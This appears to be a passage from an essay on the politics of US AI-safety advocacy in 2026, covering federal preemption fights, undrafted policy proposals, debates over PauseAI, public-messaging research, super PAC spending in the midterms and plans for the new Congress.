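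Later that year Republican leaders tried to put a similar override in the annual defence bill. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states, objected. Congress left the override out. Advocacy groups also seem to have kept working together. At least ten of the 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate in September also signed another letter against preemption, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised in February 2026.

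Their opponents also organise around preemption. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, asked for a temporary override that would leave existing laws in force and give Congress time to write a national one. In March another coalition praised President Trump's legislative framework for AI in a letter published by Independent Women (2026). Even a temporary override can become a lasting one, as happened with the cigarette law.

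In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, organisations urged Congress to reject a draft bill even though they thought some of it worthwhile, including its transparency rules for the largest developers. They argued that Congress could pass those parts separately "whenever it likes", but it hasn't done so. Refusing to trade state laws for the bill's provisions still makes sense for anyone who thinks the state laws are stronger, although it doesn't bring a federal evaluation gate any closer.

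### Policies that nobody drafts

Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy wrote the 2024 licensing bill, blamed the movement's weakness on how it spends its money. He estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and a colleague later put the ratio closer to five to one. Green-Lowe guessed that an average congressional staffer can spare 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI. A staffer with so little time can act on a finished bill but not on a paper that lists considerations.

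He listed eleven "orphaned policies", his term for proposals that nobody turns into legal text or shows to officials. For example, researchers had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with the public, but nobody had written the clause for a company's charter. The center itself had favoured compulsory insurance for developers without working out how much cover to require.

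Outside researchers can't test a model properly without access to it, and Green-Lowe knew of nobody lobbying to guarantee that access. Someone would have to decide which researchers qualify, how much they may see and what conditions a company may impose. He warned that if a developer could make testers promise not to criticise its products, a favourable review would mean nothing. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR settled several of these questions, but only for one company and one evaluator.

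People drafting a bill also have to answer questions they could skip in a paper. Staffers kept asking the center which department would run its proposed licensing office. The center first considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its employees said the agency was not a regulator and didn't want to become one. The center then settled on a new office in the Commerce Department.

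By mid-2025 the center was out of money. Green-Lowe announced that it would close unless it found funding within 30 days, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* soon reported that it had closed. The same newsletter announced the launch of the Alliance for Secure AI, which later signed the September 2026 letter. In two years the center had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, and three congressional offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills. A former employee wrote that nobody really knew how much difference this made. He blamed funders for setting the bar for advocacy too high, and the center for hiring too quickly, which had left people in jobs that didn't suit them and gaps in technical expertise.

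Green-Lowe was raising money when he made his diagnosis, and the ratio was his own estimate. His point about drafting has held up better. When senators wanted legislative language in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had a draft ready, while the September signatories had only their three demands.

Some readers thought most of the orphaned policies deserved to be left undrafted. One argued that a few policies do nearly all the good and that some attractive ones would do harm, so a healthy field should propose far more than it drafts. After a quick review of the list, this reader thought only three of the eleven were clearly good and important: a promise not to prosecute companies for agreeing on safety standards, an international hotline for AI emergencies, and monitoring of large computing clusters. The reader was most doubtful about industry standards because they could easily create a false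 sense of security, which is also the complaint about safetywashing.

Green-Lowe replied that he didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as long on the ideas. He knew of no organisation that compared proposals, picked a few and wrote them up. His critic had made a rough start on that comparison in one comment.

In another reply, a member of the French AI safety centre CeSIA thought that coalitions could form around red lines, meaning outcomes that no developer may risk. Rival governments might accept such lines, as they accepted limits on nuclear weapons, and companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the risks they would not tolerate. But the lines so far were too vague to apply. Even if they were precise, someone would have to test whether a model was about to cross one, so the coalition would soon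 face the same argument over what evaluations can detect.

Green-Lowe tried to coordinate American advocates and found it somewhat helpful. He didn't expect discussion alone to make them choose a common project, because their organisations have different funders, principles and interests.

### Wanting a pause but not PauseAI

A computer science student raised a similar puzzle on LessWrong. Many people there thought slowing AI would be good, yet few publicly supported PauseAI, the best-known group asking for it. The student thought these people should either support PauseAI or build something better, and couldn't see why they were doing neither.

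Some readers thought PauseAI's proposed limits would have banned harmless models, including one that a reader said he could train himself. Others found its list of risks exaggerated, or thought that asking for a pause would use up influence they needed for achievable measures. One feared that a pause would push research into secret military programmes. One supporter admitted to feeling silly about protesting, since writing long policy reports earns more respect.

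Readers disagreed most sharply about whether people can support a general aim while rejecting every specific version of it. One thought they could, arguing that pausing AI is more popular than PauseAI, but that any group that acted would have to choose priorities and slogans, and would lose many of the people who liked the idea. Another found this very strange, because it would mean that a widely supported policy could never become law. The second reader would have liked to see ten or more groups, each with its own version, pushing roughly the same way.

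Both sides then turned to nuclear weapons. The sceptic's ally argued that nearly everyone would welcome universal disarmament, but that any particular plan might tilt the balance of power without achieving it. He added that the anti-nuclear movement had done a lot of harm because it managed to stop nuclear power stations rather than weapons, which has made global warming worse. His opponent answered that the world has about a sixth as many nuclear weapons as in 1986, but conceded that the collapse of the Soviet Union probably explains more of the fall than the protests do.

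The warning about power stations seems the most relevant to AI. Protesters could block a power station because it needed local approval, which a weapons programme did not. Data centres also need local approval, and 43 American cities voted in November to restrict them. An advocate of a halt might welcome those votes, although a data centre can serve hospitals as well as train frontier models, and a company that loses one site can look for another. A movement of ten different campaigns would tend to win the easiest fights, which might not be the ones that reduce the risk of catastrophe.

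Still, the sceptic's argument would apply to every law, since any law will disappoint some of the people who wanted something like it. Those people can usually accept a version they didn't choose if they prefer it to nothing.

Moderate and radical groups can also divide the work. A radical group can demand a ban in public, which makes an audit requirement look reasonable, while a moderate group negotiates the audit. Movements often develop this way without planning it, and the two wings usually criticise each other a good deal. There is little evidence that this works for AI. Casar and Sanders introduced their ban two months after the FRONTIER Act, so the ban can't have made that bill look moderate when it first appeared, though it may when both come back in January.

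The radical wing can also damage the moderate one. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* accused the group of copying climate protesters without the scientific consensus that climate protesters can cite, and of courting anyone who dislikes AI for any reason. Another critic blamed PauseAI for a protest at which activists called the head of an effective altruism organisation a murderer. The activists belonged to Stop AI, a separate group, and the critic corrected the mistake, but few people outside the movement would know the difference. A PauseAI organiser replied that PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders over their plans for illegal and disruptive protests.

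### Landau-Taylor's case against the whole strategy

Landau-Taylor thought that the lack of a common platform made the movement easy to hijack. People worried about extinction first called their subject "AI safety". They switched to "alignment" when others began using the first name for smaller harms such as biased chatbots, and then lost that name too. AI companies also benefited from the movement's contacts and money. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist groups, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Landau-Taylor argued that the movement had inspired people to build superintelligence by warning that it was possible and immensely powerful.

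He expected the same result in Washington. He wrote that a government that believes AI will decide the future will fund it for military purposes, as it has other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a standstill. He also didn't think the extra time advocates say they want would help. In his view, American institutions were getting worse at handling hard problems, so AI that arrived later could easily be more dangerous.

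Readers of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* disagreed about what the time gained by slowing AI is for. In the LessWrong discussion, several said it was for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates even while governments decline to act, though one of them doubted that researchers would solve the problem even in 100 years. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that a dangerous technology would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower progress would leave more time to learn from them.

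A PauseAI organiser answered the charge that delay would achieve nothing. The organiser argued that a treaty would need monitoring, governments that believed in it, and voters who understood the danger and could make themselves heard over the companies, and that a society with all of these would be better prepared for AI even before the treaty took effect. The argument also makes a pause look a long way off, because almost everything has to go right first.

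Other readers rejected the idea that the movement should have one plan. One argued that people are reacting to a new danger that nobody understands well, so their reactions will differ, and a single plan might not even be desirable. Another thought Landau-Taylor had misdescribed the policy groups, most of which want transparency, safety research and groundwork for international agreements rather than a pause.

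Landau-Taylor's confidence that there was no reason to expect superintelligence soon now looks misplaced. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites evidence, including a recent METR report, that companies may be able to automate AI research fully as soon as 2027. Landau-Taylor's prediction about the government looks better, given President Trump's enthusiasm for superintelligence, although no military programme has absorbed the companies. The votes against preemption show that a coalition without a platform can beat an organised industry, at least when it only has to stop a bill.

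### What moves the public

Most of the movement's arguments concern extinction, which may be the wrong message for a mass campaign. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction came last with 14. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

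The trial took place in Britain before the Hugging Face attack, so its results may not apply to American voters now. Arguments about extinction also seem to persuade legislators more than the public. A three-person team at ControlAI used them to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Groups may not have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe without making them worry less about immediate harms.

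A broad message attracts allies who want different things. A family that signs a petition because of its electricity bill has no stake in whether evaluators can publish their findings. Child safety groups are closer allies because they already want outsiders to test products, but they would be satisfied with tests that had nothing to do with biological weapons. Even if public pressure leads to a law, people with expertise still have to make sure it covers frontier models.

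### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The campaign's biggest advocate for regulation therefore depended partly on a company the regulations would cover.

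The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published two days after the election, when two races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

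The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry did worse in competitive races. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless she left out the safe seats. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the South Carolina race alone.

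Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost his primary in June even though his side spent nearly twice as much as the other. But the result also hurt Leading the Future, which had opposed him. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation. Safety advocates mobilised, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

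Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI laws that the group's funders oppose. Public opinion probably had more influence. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Public First's clearest gain was helping Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law, win seats in the House. Both know how to write AI laws. Their election partly fills the gap Green-Lowe described, although that gap was in drafting by outside groups, and two new members of a large majority will have plenty of other work.

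### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Wiblin has published a plan based on this arithmetic. Congress could first pass measures that already have bipartisan support, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train stronger models. Whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" might also attract enough Republicans. Congress could fund CAISI through spending bills that a president finds hard to veto, and senators could question and reject nominees for AI-related posts.

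His fourth suggestion would do the most for evaluations. Committees could make company staff say under oath whether they had withheld safety test results because they were embarrassing. This would require no new law and would reach results that California's disclosure rules miss because companies choose what to report. But committees can ask only about tests that somebody ran, and their members would need good advice on what to ask.

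Wiblin doesn't think these measures are enough. He wants to slow development while models are around human level, so that companies have time to check them, but he doubts that Congress will override a veto to do this without another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack. Willingness to act might be 10 or 100 times greater after such a shock, so he wants people to write good legislation now, while there is time to think. Green-Lowe asked for something similar before his organisation closed.

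Wiblin expects the politics after such a shock to be very different. Voters might want politicians to punish AI companies, not spare them inconvenience. Most legislators would know little about the subject and would need a message they could explain in a sentence. He guesses it will be "ban superintelligence".

Like the 2023 statement, the call for a ban works as a slogan because people can support it without agreeing on anything else. A law would need tests to decide what the ban covers, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. Supporters of evaluations and supporters of a ban have reason to draft those tests together now, because after a disaster Congress might vote on whatever text was ready.
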